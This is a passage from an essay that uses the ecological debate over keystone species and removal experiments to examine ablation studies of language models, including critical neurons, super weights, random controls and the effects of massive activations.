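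Comparison with a random control can greatly change what an ablation result seems to show. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the 1 per cent of units that responded most to grammar lowered accuracy on grammatical tests by 7.9 per cent. Ablating random units lowered it by 5.8 per cent, so nearly three-quarters of the effect was not specific to the chosen units. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much clearer contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating five selected heads reduced performance on school maths problems by about 41 per cent with zero ablation and about 36 per cent with mean ablation, while ablating five random heads reduced it by about 6 per cent.

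Yet the 12 neurons in the capitals experiment passed this test easily. Removing random components shows the effect of losing something else, whereas a half cage disturbs the same plot in the same way as a full cage but leaves the predators in place. A closer equivalent for a network is to keep the chosen component but replace its output with the one it produces on an input that differs only in ways that should not matter. On the name task, that input could be a sentence with the same names in the same roles but a different shop. If the right name's logit still falls, the replacement itself is lowering it.

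The second experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* came close to this. It used two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question the author chose 12 neurons and patched in their outputs from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, and random neurons never did so. (Often far fewer than 12 neurons were enough. The author tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.)

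Values from an unrelated two-step question should not point the model towards Simba, but they still reduced the margin by a median of 85 to 92 per cent of its original size, depending on the model. The matching patch reduced it by 152 to 189 per cent. About half of the effect may therefore be general disruption, although the estimates are very uncertain with only ten or eleven questions per model.

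Current studies run some of these controls. Many ablate random components for comparison, and several repeat their main results with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation and reran its main experiments with means, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used mean ablation and found the results more variable when it switched to zeros. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing weights with replacing them by their overall average, which made little difference because that average was close to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* used only zero ablation, because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads in early trials, and it limits its claims to the effects of turning heads off completely.

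Swapping in outputs from inputs that should not matter seems to be rarer. The *Lion King* question comes from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, which removed 18 neurons from a much larger model and got the answer "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons for comparison had little effect, but Goodfire does not say in its write-up what it replaced the removed neurons' outputs with.

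## The keystone species concept and its critics

A well-controlled removal experiment measures how much a species affects its community. Calling that species a keystone also means claiming that its effect is unusually large and that few of the surrounding species could match it. Ecologists have argued since the 1990s about what evidence would justify those claims and whether they hold beyond the site of the experiment.

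### From one starfish to five kinds of keystone

The keystone of an arch is the wedge-shaped block at the top that stops the other stones from falling. Paine adopted the word after the palaeoecologist Estella Leopold suggested that his starfish results deserved an evocative name, according to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on ‘Keystone Species’* (2024). In a 1969 note, he wrote that the activities and abundance of such a species determine whether its community persists unaltered. He added that keystones may be unimportant "as energy transformers", so a species could matter greatly even if little of the community's food passed through it.

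*The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation* (Mills, Soule and Doak, 1993) describes two requirements in early uses of the term. The predator had to prefer one prey species and control its numbers, and that prey had to be able to drive out other species if unchecked. *Pisaster* and the mussels it eats met both requirements.

Paine's other example has fared worse. In the 1960s a coral-eating starfish was destroying parts of the Great Barrier Reef, and Paine suggested that large snails called tritons had controlled it until souvenir hunters collected too many of them. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker, in *The keystone species concept* (2012), point out that a triton eats only about one of these starfish a week. The locations of the first outbreak also didn't match the places tourists visited most, and further outbreaks followed in 1979, 1994 and 2003, although tritons had been legally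 protected since 1969. They also criticize the work at Mukkaw Bay more generally, because Paine removed only *Pisaster* and so had no direct evidence that removing some other species would have mattered less.

Other ecologists soon applied the word to species that were not predators. Mills and colleagues sorted these uses into five kinds:

| Kind of keystone | Example | Expected result of removal |
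|---|---|---|
| Predator | Sea otters, which eat sea urchins | Urchins multiply and eat the kelp that other species live in |
| Prey | Snowshoe hares, which feed lynx | Lynx numbers may crash, with knock-on effects on their other prey |
| Plant | Fig trees in tropical forests | Animals that rely on the fruit disappear |
| Link | Hummingbirds that pollinate flowers | Some plants fail to reproduce |
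| Modifier | Beavers, which build dams | Species that need the altered habitat disappear |

Ecologists disagree even about whether removing a keystone prey species would raise or lower diversity. In one model, a prey species that tolerates heavy hunting keeps predators numerous, and the predators then wipe out more vulnerable prey, so removing the tolerant species would raise diversity. In a modified version, the vulnerable species survive because predators switch to the tolerant one whenever the others become scarce, so removing it would lower diversity. Some ecologists ignored the original requirements altogether. For example, two called fire ants keystone predators because crop pests increased without them, although the ants eat many kinds of prey, none of them a strong competitor.

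Mills and colleagues also looked for every study that called a species a keystone and specified how the community changes when that species is removed. They found four, all with losses of about half or more, but the studies measured different things: species living on rock, grazer species, the biomass of birds and mammals, and genera of extinct mammals. Only the two marine studies had observed the loss. Mills and colleagues warned against using this pattern to define a keystone as any species whose removal makes the community lose half its members.

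### The critique of 1993

Mills and colleagues argued that ecologists should stop labelling species as keystones, mainly because nobody could say which species were *not* keystones. This was becoming a practical problem because some conservationists wanted to use the US Endangered Species Act to protect keystones in particular, which an agency couldn't do without a definition.

The best test of a candidate keystone species would be a removal experiment with replicate plots, a list of species to monitor, drawn up in advance, and enough time for those species to respond. Few researchers can run such experiments on more than a handful of species, so they test the ones they already suspect. Mills and colleagues expected this to produce a subjective list of keystones that would leave out similarly important species nobody had thought to remove.

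They also objected that the word "keystone" suggests a fixed property of a species. The role depends on the physical setting, on which other species are present, and on how those species respond, so a species could be a keystone in one population and not in the next. Losing several non-keystone species together might also do as much damage as losing one keystone, a risk that cannot be identified from a list of keystones.

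The keystone label matters most to conservation if a few species have large effects and most have small ones, because protecting those few would then protect much of the community. If most species matter about equally, a programme that saves only the supposed keystones will fail to protect the rest. Mills and colleagues pointed out that food-web modellers had generally assumed that species have more nearly equal effects, without much evidence for that either.

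At the time, only one study had measured how interaction strengths were distributed in part or all of a community. In 1992 Paine reported the effect of each of seven species of grazing invertebrates on young brown algae, their main food. Two had strong effects and the other five had almost none. This pattern, which he described as "a few strong interactions embedded in a majority of negligible effects", supports the keystone concept. But two out of seven is 29 per cent, and if that share of all species were strong interactors, they would hardly be exceptional.

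The experiment can't show which reading is right. Even if the seven grazers had been a random sample, two out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 71 per cent. Mills and colleagues note that the seven were only some of the grazers in a single community, and that Paine measured only one kind of interaction. A grazer with no effect on young algae might still matter, for instance as food for a predator.

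### A formula for community importance

In December 1994 a small group of ecologists met in Hilo, Hawaii, to agree on a definition. *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, by Power and colleagues, is the fullest statement of their position. It defines a keystone as a species whose effect is large, and disproportionately large for its abundance. Paine was one of the ten authors, and so was Mills, who had called for dropping the label three years earlier.

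To make the definition measurable, they proposed an index of community importance:

CI = (t_N − t_D)/t_N × 1/p

Here t is a measurable trait of the community, such as the number of species or the amount of plant growth. Its value is t_N in the intact community and t_D after the species is deleted, so the first part of the formula is the proportional change in the trait. The symbol p is the species' abundance before its removal, usually its biomass as a proportion of that of all the other species. For a rare species, this is almost the same as its share of the total. CI is positive if the trait falls after the removal and negative if it rises.

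A species has to meet two conditions to count as a keystone. The size of CI, ignoring its sign, must be much greater than 1, which is the value for a species whose effect is in proportion to its abundance. The total effect, (t_N − t_D)/t_N, must also be large enough to detect in a noisy natural system and to change that system profoundly. Three invented species in a community of 20 show why both conditions are necessary:

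| Species removed | Species count before and after | Total effect | p | CI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce predator | 20 → 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | Keystone |
| Abundant seaweed | 20 → 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Dominant |
| Very scarce parasite | 20 → 19 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 500 | Neither |

The predator and the seaweed have the same total effect, but the predator's is 50 times what its abundance would suggest. The seaweed is a dominant species, which matters because it is so abundant. The parasite has the highest CI of the three, but its total effect is too small to meet the other condition. Power and colleagues give the example of a virus that makes wildebeest sneeze, which might have a large effect for its tiny biomass and still not matter to the community, unlike a distemper virus that kills lions.

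The formula's numerator is a total effect, c − r in the earlier notation, so a species can have a CI near zero if other species take over its role.

The index has an awkward limit. A trait such as the number of species can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so when the trait falls, CI can't exceed 1/p, which is 2 for the seaweed. A very abundant species can therefore never qualify as a keystone through the losses it prevents, however severe. There is no such limit when the trait rises.

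The choice of trait can also reverse the sign of CI. For *Pisaster*, the fall from 15 to eight species on the rock itself gives a total effect of 0.47. The rise from about 45 to 300 species that Lafferty and Suchanek report for the whole community gives about −5.7. If starfish made up 5 per cent of the biomass, CI would be about 9 on the first count and −113 on the second. *Pisaster* is a keystone on either count, but it maintains diversity on the first and suppresses it on the second.

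Cottee-Jones and Whittaker object that most species have a tiny share of a community's biomass, so dividing by p could make most species, and almost every top predator, keystones. This is a fair objection to requiring that CI be much greater than 1, but also requiring a large total effect would exclude many of those species. Still, neither requirement has a numerical threshold. Power and colleagues thought it too early to set thresholds, and Cottee-Jones and Whittaker reported 16 years later that there were still none.

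Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. Suppose an experiment finds that removing a species lowers a trait by 5 per cent, give or take 5 points. For a species with p = 0.5, CI is 0.1, give or take 0.1. For one with p = 0.001, it is 50, give or take 50, so the species could be a candidate keystone or have no effect. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker report that Gotelli and colleagues avoided scaling by abundance for this reason when they compared species in Spanish soil crusts.

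Abundance can be measured by number of individuals or by biomass, and the choice can change whether a species counts as keystone. The ecologist Anne Salomon told Quanta Magazine that salmon are not a keystone species because removing one salmon from a river has little effect. She was measuring effect per individual, as Paine did in his study of grazers. By that measure, a single huge tree might look very important even if its effect per tonne were ordinary. Power and colleagues preferred biomass but let researchers choose the measure of abundance, the trait and the length of the experiment. They described this as a trade-off between flexibility and rigour.

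### The same starfish in different places

The best evidence that a keystone role depends on the setting comes from *Pisaster* itself. Menge and colleagues (*The Keystone Species Concept*, 1994) compared wave-exposed and sheltered shores at two Oregon sites, Boiler Bay and Strawberry Hill. They moved clumps of 50 mussels to plots with and without starfish and recorded how long the mussels survived. They also marked patches of rock in the same plots and watched which animals recolonised them.

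All the transplanted mussels died within two weeks on the exposed shore at Strawberry Hill, but took more than a year to die on the sheltered shore at Boiler Bay. Removing starfish affected the recolonisation of the rock only on the exposed shore at Strawberry Hill, where mussels took over within nine months. Five months later, whelks had halted the mussels' advance. These predatory snails had become larger and more numerous without the starfish, much as the snails did on Paine's strip.

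Menge and colleagues found that starfish acted as a keystone on exposed headlands. In a sheltered cove, starfish, whelks and possibly other predators shared a weaker effect, which the researchers called diffuse predation. At the other sheltered location, sand regularly buried the shore and predators made little difference. Power and colleagues add that the starfish *Pisaster* was sometimes a keystone in one place but not in another only tens of metres away.

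In later work at two Oregon sites, *Keystone Predation and Interaction Strength* (Navarrete and Menge, 1996) removed starfish, whelks or both, and found that starfish preyed heavily on transplanted mussels at every combination of site and wave exposure. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result about recolonisation. A keystone predator needs prey that would otherwise take over, so starfish may eat every transplanted mussel yet have little influence on a shore where few young mussels settle.

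In the same experiment, whelks had no important effect on mussel survival while starfish were present, but a substantial one after the starfish were removed. An individual starfish had 100 to 1,000 times the effect of an individual whelk, though the difference between the whole populations was only two- to tenfold. An ecologist who removed only the whelks would have called them redundant. Navarrete and Menge recommend no longer using that word for predators because it hides their capacity to compensate.

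Ecologists would save a great deal of fieldwork if they could recognise a keystone species in advance. Menge and colleagues surveyed 17 examples and found that predators preferred the prey most likely to take over in communities both with and without keystone predators, so this preference did not reliably distinguish the two. Neither did any of 11 other proposed traits. The one promising candidate was how fast prey arrived and grew, which depends more on the place and the prey than on the predator. Seventeen cases is a small sample for testing so many traits, so some of them may still have predictive value.

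A predator that controls one prey species may not control others. Hakai Magazine reports research by an ecologist named Gravem, who found that a different sea star, *Leptasterias*, controls a common tide-pool snail that one might have expected *Pisaster* to control. Mary Power told Quanta Magazine that Paine himself came to regard *Pisaster* as "just another sea star" in Alaska, where the mussel it prefers is absent.

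Power and colleagues list many other cases. In Californian rivers, two fish species act as keystones after winter floods but not in drought years, because the floods kill off insects and other grazers that the fish can't easily eat. In a Wisconsin lake, predatory fish act as keystones when phosphorus inputs are low to moderate, but not when inputs are high.

The number of functional equivalents (species that do a similar job) may explain some of this variation. The more a community contains, the more likely some will increase and compensate when one disappears. On South Pacific islands, large fruit bats and birds both spread seeds. People have wiped out all the fruit-eating and nectar-feeding birds on Mangaia, in the Cook Islands, leaving one bat species as the only flying vertebrate that can carry large seeds. The bat's contribution, c, could be the same as before, but the amount that other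 species could make up, r, has fallen.

On Guam, where hunters have nearly eliminated the bats, surveys found no seeds dispersed by vertebrates, whereas similar surveys in Samoa, where bats are common, found many. If this reasoning is right, each extinction tends to make more of the surviving species keystones. Power and colleagues also give the counter-argument that a badly damaged community may have too little organisation left for any species to hold it together.

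The damage from ablating an attention head also varies from text to text, though the ecologists do not make this comparison. A researcher can measure that variation by rerunning the ablation on thousands of texts, while Menge and colleagues needed repeated field seasons to compare four stretches of shore.

### Definitions and lists since 1996

The argument continued after the agreement at Hilo. In 1997 Stuart Hurlbert published a critique titled *Functional importance vs keystoneness*. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker cite both it and Mills and colleagues for objections to the methods and subjectivity of keystone claims. The distinction in Hurlbert's title is useful. Mussels are important on Paine's shore, since hundreds of species live among them, but they are also enormously abundant.

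Davic (2003) tried to make prediction possible by narrowing the definition. He defined a keystone as a species with a large top-down effect on diversity and competition relative to its share of the biomass in its functional group, a set of species with similar roles. This definition avoids the need to weigh a whole community, but it excludes pollinators, fig trees and other species whose effects are not top-down.

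Cottee-Jones and Whittaker would have preferred a precise definition with thresholds but saw little prospect of one, so they instead defined a keystone broadly, as any species "of demonstrable importance for ecosystem function". They argue that this at least matches how people use the word and avoids false precision. But mussels, trees and corals all qualify, so the word would no longer distinguish a scarce species with a large effect from an abundant one. They concede that their definition may confirm that the term has become vague enough to explain almost anything.

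Researchers have continued to label more species as keystones. *The diversity of animals identified as keystone species* (Shukla, Gaynor and colleagues, 2023) lists 230 animals that researchers had given the label, from bull sharks to the cabbage butterfly. Half of those with a known mass weigh less than about 430 grams, so the popular image of a keystone as a large carnivore is misleading. Half of the 230 are consumers, 44 per cent modify habitats and 5 per cent are prey.

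*From Diversity to Disruption* (Shukla, 2023), the master's thesis behind that paper, gives more detail on the evidence. For 123 of the species, the study that used the label also presented primary evidence of an effect on the community, from experiments, observations or models. For the other 107, researchers applied the label afterwards, based on earlier studies. Shukla accepted these judgements without checking whether each species met the two conditions of 1996. The list is therefore a good guide to how ecologists use the word, but it can't show how common keystones are. It contains only species that somebody chose to study and then called a keystone, the selection problem Mills and colleagues described.

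### Leaving out every species in turn

Removing every species in a community one at a time avoids that problem, and bacteria make it practical. In *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms*, Pearl Mizrahi, Lee and colleagues (2025) mixed 16 species of marine bacteria and grew them for two weeks on each of eight food sources, such as glucose or glycogen. They repeated the experiment 16 times for each food, leaving out a different species each time, and checked which of the others survived.

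In 115 of the 128 cases, leaving out one species did not change which others survived. It changed the fate of one other species in 12 cases and of two in the remaining case. All but one of these changes were invasions, where a species that had died out in the full mixture survived once a competitor was missing, and the other was the disappearance of a species. Since an omission could have affected up to 15 other species but never affected more than two, the researchers concluded that none of the 16 was a keystone on any of the foods.

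The figure of 115 makes the communities look more resilient than they were, because many of the omitted species would have died out anyway. On the sugar raffinose, for example, only five of the 16 species survived in the full mixture. Leaving out any of the other 11 made no difference, but for three of the five survivors, omission let a new species in. Effects were fairly common among the survivors, though they were small and usually seemed to involve another species taking the missing one's place, as when the pocket mouse moved onto the plots without kangaroo rats. Pearl Mizrahi and colleagues also omitted each species from the start, which is closer to training a network without a component than to ablating one after training.

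They explain the result with a model of competing species. When they assigned the strengths of competition at random, the model produced more knock-on effects than the experiment. It matched the experiment when some species were weak competitors in general, tending to suffer badly from several others rather than just one. A weak species gains little when one competitor disappears, because the rest still hold it back. This explanation may not apply to a shore with predatory starfish, since the bacteria had no predators. Bacterial communities can also have keystones. In an earlier experiment by another team, leaving one species out of a seven-species community from maize roots caused five others to disappear.

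Nobody can carry out such experiments on the bacteria in a person's gut. In *Identifying keystone species in microbial communities using deep learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network on samples from guts, mouths, soils and corals. The network learned to predict how abundant each species in a sample would be from a list of the species present. The researchers then deleted one species from the list and compared the predicted community with the original. This changes only the network's input and leaves the network itself intact, so it is not ablation.

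On their scale from 0 to 1, the highest score was around 0.2. Yang-Yu Liu, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that this "is really not a big number". Liu thinks many microbes can replace each other, and that a species may still be a keystone in one person's gut but not in another's.

These scores are predictions, and they depend on why the training samples differ. If a bacterium is missing mainly from people who have taken antibiotics, the predicted effect of its absence may include changes that the drug caused. Checking a sample of predictions against laboratory communities like Pearl Mizrahi's would show how serious this problem is.

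A more common shortcut starts from a network diagram that links species whose abundances rise and fall together. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* describes how researchers pick out highly connected species as likely keystones, then delete them from the diagram to see whether it breaks up. Some methods also check that the candidates are scarce. But deleting a species from a diagram of correlations gives no evidence about how living microbes would respond. *Quorum-sensing microbial dark matter enables core functions in wastewater microbiomes* picked candidates from a diagram of 986 species and then simulated removals with the deep-learning method. Both steps used data on the same species' abundances, so agreement between them would be weaker support than an actual removal.

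### Whether the word is worth keeping

Mills and colleagues admitted that giving up the popular and evocative word "keystone" would make it harder to talk to policymakers and the public, but they thought this worthwhile if ecologists instead measured the strength of interactions and reported how it varied from place to place. Bruce Menge wrote in 1994 that the concept would remain useful as one model among several. Thirty years later, he told Quanta Magazine that if enough places protected their habitats and biodiversity, he was not sure the idea would be "all that critical".

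The best practical reason to keep the keystone concept is its value as a warning. *Pisaster* shows that protecting the most abundant species first, though reasonable, can go badly wrong. Power and colleagues conclude that land managers should leave a wide margin of safety even for species with no obvious role. The warning doesn't require a list of keystones, and a list could even weaken it by suggesting that the species left off are safe to lose. Power and colleagues also complained that the field was "littered with far too many untested anecdotal" examples.

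Diane Srivastava, an ecologist who defends the concept, points out that protecting one species can sometimes benefit many others. She also says that weak interactions may be among the most important for stability. Many weak interactions can together keep a community stable, and removing a single species would not reveal their combined importance.

Both sides want the same measurements, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the most important species form a distinct group. Power and colleagues suggested that the values of CI in a community might follow a single bell curve around zero, which would make any line between keystones and other species arbitrary. Or the values might form separate clusters, with a few species far from the rest, and the label would then describe a real division. In 1996 they knew of few studies, if any, that had measured this distribution. In the bacterial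 experiment, a rare case in which researchers tested every species, no separate group of keystones appeared.

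## Neurons and weights called critical in language models

No single bacterial species in that experiment brought down the rest when it was absent. But several studies report that language models contain tiny groups of neurons, or even single weights, whose removal leaves a model unable to write a sensible sentence. One team calls its groups "keystone neurons".

### Three searches for critical parts

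Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, looked for individual weights that were critical. They ran one prompt through each model and searched the matrix that produces each MLP's output for a position where an unusually large input led to an unusually large output. They called the weight at that position a "super weight", set it to zero, and repeated the search until the largest activations had shrunk. No model had more than six super weights.

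Zeroing the one super weight in Llama-7B lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70 to 35 per cent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. (A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.) As a control, Yu and colleagues removed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

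Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons in that order, adding one at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Zeroing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,400. With their critical neurons zeroed, the three largest models tested on benchmarks scored zero on all seven. Zeroing up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by activation size or by gradient did far less damage.

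The stopping rule guarantees at least a tenfold rise in perplexity whenever the search succeeds, so the informative results are how few neurons had to be removed and how far perplexity rose past that threshold. Both vary widely between models. Removing three neurons from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity to about 6 × 10²¹. In Qwen2.5-32B, it took 45 neurons to raise perplexity to 101, and removing 1,000 did not produce a hundredfold rise.

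Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task. They gave each of 19 models four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and arithmetic in Chinese. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their part of the network on all four prompts, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones as a group. The final sets contained 22 to 11,483 neurons, or 0.002 to 0.24 per cent of the total. Removing them reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks in every model, whereas removing the same number of random neurons usually had little effect.

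### Single neurons or whole groups

Llama-7B's super weight is a clear case of a single part with a large effect. The neuron studies are harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues report only group removals. In a set of 90 neurons, all 90 might be important, or only a few. Ecologists faced the same limit when they excluded several species of kangaroo rat together and called them a keystone guild.

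Qin and colleagues argue that the neurons they call critical work as a unit, because perplexity hardly changes until the last one is removed, and then jumps. They also write that masking any one of them alone has little effect. But their curves show neurons removed cumulatively, and would look the same if only the last neuron mattered. They could test this by removing that neuron alone in each model and reporting the results.

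### Abundance in a network

Ji and colleagues ran more controls than most ablation studies. Removing random neurons from the same type of matrix did little damage. Removing the neurons with the largest weights did more damage, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics from 75 to 11 per cent, but it did not reduce the score on any benchmark to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random removal reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero only when about 144,000 neurons were removed, 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set.

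Ji and colleagues selected the keystone neurons by their activation, but none of these controls had matching activation. Ablating a random set of the same size therefore removes much less signal. An ecologist who felled ten oaks and pulled up ten random plants could not conclude from the comparison that oaks are keystones, because the oaks are much larger. The meadow experiment that Díaz and colleagues describe avoided this problem by removing equal weights of rare and common plants.

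The community importance index depends heavily on whether p, the set's share of the model, is measured by neuron count or by activation. If the measured trait is accuracy and it falls to zero, the proportional change is 1, so the index is 1/p. Suppose a set contains 0.2 per cent of a model's neurons but carries 20 per cent of its total activation. Its index is 500 by neuron count and 5 by activation. The 20 per cent is hypothetical, since Ji and colleagues do not report the set's share of activation.

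| Measure of abundance | p | Community importance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 0.002 | 500 |
| Share of total activation | 0.2 | 5 |

An index of 500 would make the set an extreme keystone, but an index of 5 is much closer to 1, the value for a dominant species. Neurons selected for strong activity may therefore be more like a dominant species, such as the mussels on Paine's shore, than a keystone species, such as the starfish.

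Researchers also disagree about what to count as a neuron. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of every learned matrix, which gives about 1.2 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The proportions that Qin and colleagues report imply about 226 million in Llama-3-8B, a model of the same size and design. Switching from the first count to the second would multiply the importance of the same number of neurons by about 180.

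Activation is a closer equivalent of biomass, but its scale is partly arbitrary. In the MLPs of most current models, doubling a neuron's activation and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream also stays the same, so it would probably be a better measure of abundance. However, this measure would not cover all of Ji and colleagues' neurons, because some only affect which tokens attention heads attend to and add nothing to the stream directly.

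Dominance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, removing the most active neurons should always cause a collapse, yet Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 of them from each of three large models and saw only moderate damage. They ranked neurons differently from Ji and colleagues in several ways, so the two results don't directly conflict. To help settle the matter, one could compare the effect of removing a keystone set with the effect of removing other neurons from the same layers that together write equally long vectors.

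### Tasks, inputs and models

Ji and colleagues required neurons to be strongly active on all four prompts, so a neuron that was active only during programming would not appear in their sets. Because this method selects for general importance, its results can't show that important neurons are usually important for everything. Ji and colleagues cite other studies in which removing particular neurons mainly affected one language or one kind of task.

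Even their random removals affected some subjects more than others. Zeroing 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy in mathematics from 94 to 64 per cent but left accuracy in general knowledge at 82 per cent. Several other models trained to reason at length showed a similar gap. Small errors may accumulate more in long solutions, but the experiment did not test this.

The keystone sets are fairly stable across prompts. Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five groups of prompts and compared the sets in pairs. On average, the neurons common to both sets made up 74 to 97 per cent of those in either, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the sets are not just a product of how the prompts were worded. But every group covered the same four kinds of task, and the multilingual prompt was always arithmetic in Chinese. Stability also fits the dominance explanation, since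 a tree species that covers half a forest would appear in every survey of it.

Qin and colleagues report finding the same three neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model from 16 passages in five languages. The search was less reliable on very short inputs. For Llama-3.3-70B, it settled on seven neurons when the text had at least ten tokens, but returned between 10 and 39 for shorter texts.

How widely super weights are found across models depends partly on how researchers look for them. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed weights at positions published by Yu and colleagues or found with their method, and perplexity rose drastically in all five models tested. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights instead and found no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but zeroing large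 weights was also harmless in Yu and colleagues' control. One of the five unaffected models was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in which Qin and colleagues found 11 critical neurons, so the search rule is a likelier explanation for that model's result than an absence of critical parts.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks called experts, provide better evidence of real differences. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, removed candidate super weights from four such models, and three could still write coherently. Wesel suggests that training spreads the work among experts, so that no one weight becomes indispensable. The exception was a Qwen3 model, whose super weights lay in the same three experts that another team had already found to be critical. Ji and colleagues found keystone sets in all four mixture-of-experts models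 they tested, but three of these sets contained more than 6,000 neurons each.

### What a score of zero means

A model that guesses on a four-option test should score about 25 per cent. A score of zero therefore means the model is not giving answers the scoring program recognises, which can happen without any loss of knowledge. On one benchmark, Qin and colleagues accepted only answers in the exact form "The answer is (X)".

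Accuracy and perplexity can give very different estimates of the damage. When Ji and colleagues removed the keystone set from Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to zero on every test, but the model could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after a random removal. Subramanian and colleagues saw the reverse in OLMo-7B, where perplexity rose about 4,400-fold but accuracy on school science questions fell only from 73 to 60.5 per cent. Their test counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the model did not have to write anything.

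Wesel saw both effects in the Qwen3 model. Without its super weights, it wrote gibberish but still scored above chance when Wesel compared the logits of the four answer letters. At ordinary settings, it often ended its reply immediately. A model that does this will score zero on every test that requires a written answer, regardless of what information it retains. Ji and colleagues' description of their results, "complete capability collapse", is therefore too strong for at least some models.

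### Lost function or disturbed scale

Zeroing a super weight also changes the scale of the residual stream. In many language models, a few values in the stream, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token. Yu and colleagues found that the super weight in Llama-7B creates one, and that zeroing the weight shrank it by 75 per cent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early layers add these values, and late layers cancel them by adding the opposite values. In the layers between, normalisation turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors, which the model uses almost as if they were extra weights.

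Suppose one value in a token's vector is 100 and the others together have length 10, so the whole vector has length 100.5. Normalising the vector to length 1 shrinks the others to about 0.1. Setting the large value to zero before normalisation leaves the others with length 1, so the next layer receives them at about ten times their usual size. Halving the large value only about doubles them, and reversing its sign leaves them unchanged.

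Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of their critical neurons by different factors, and perplexity followed much the same order:

| Activations multiplied by | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 26 | 126 |

They used these results only to show that zeroing is the most damaging choice. But reversing the sign did far less harm than zeroing, which suggests that later layers depend mostly on the size of these activations. If the neurons mainly carried information about the text to later layers, reversing them would convey the opposite and should do at least as much harm as zeroing. A direct test would be to zero the neurons while holding the normalisation at its original scale. If the change in scale causes most of the damage, most of the model's performance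 should return.

When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the massive activation, however, the model regained about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell only from 1,211 to 721, about a tenth of the way back to its original value on the logarithmic scale used in training. The super weight must therefore do something besides produce the massive activation, perhaps through its effects on other tokens.

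Ji and colleagues tested whether their neurons act as constants by replacing each neuron's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its average over a response, or with its value at the first generated token. Accuracy still fell to zero, and they conclude that the model depends on the neurons' exact values at each token. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrasting earlier finding about massive activations, that setting them to zero does serious damage but setting them to their average does almost none.

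This result is puzzling, because Ji and colleagues also found that keystone neurons vary unusually little from token to token. The explanation may be that they averaged over generated tokens, whereas massive activations usually occur at the start of the prompt. If their replacement also applied while the model processed the prompt, it could have removed a spike that the average did not include. Repeating the test with a separate average for each position would show whether this happened.

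A collapse caused by scale is still a real effect of the removal, because the trained network depends on these values to set the scale. But setting the scale is a different function from storing knowledge or grammar, and models can learn to do without it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a GPT-2 model that developed no massive activations when researchers gave its attention heads an explicit constant to use instead. Sun and colleagues likewise found designs that suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

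### Training only the critical parts

Ji and colleagues' best reply to the charge that they merely broke the model comes from an experiment that removes nothing. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 mathematics problems, updating either all the weights or only those attached to keystone neurons. The table gives accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Only keystone neurons trained |
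|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83% | 70% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 29% | 45% | 50% |

Training only the keystone neurons also produced better results than full training on a task that involved recognising unsafe content, and did less harm to other abilities. Full training made the larger model worse, so almost any method that changed fewer weights might have looked good by comparison. The results from the smaller model are more persuasive, because full training helped that model and training only the keystone neurons helped it more.

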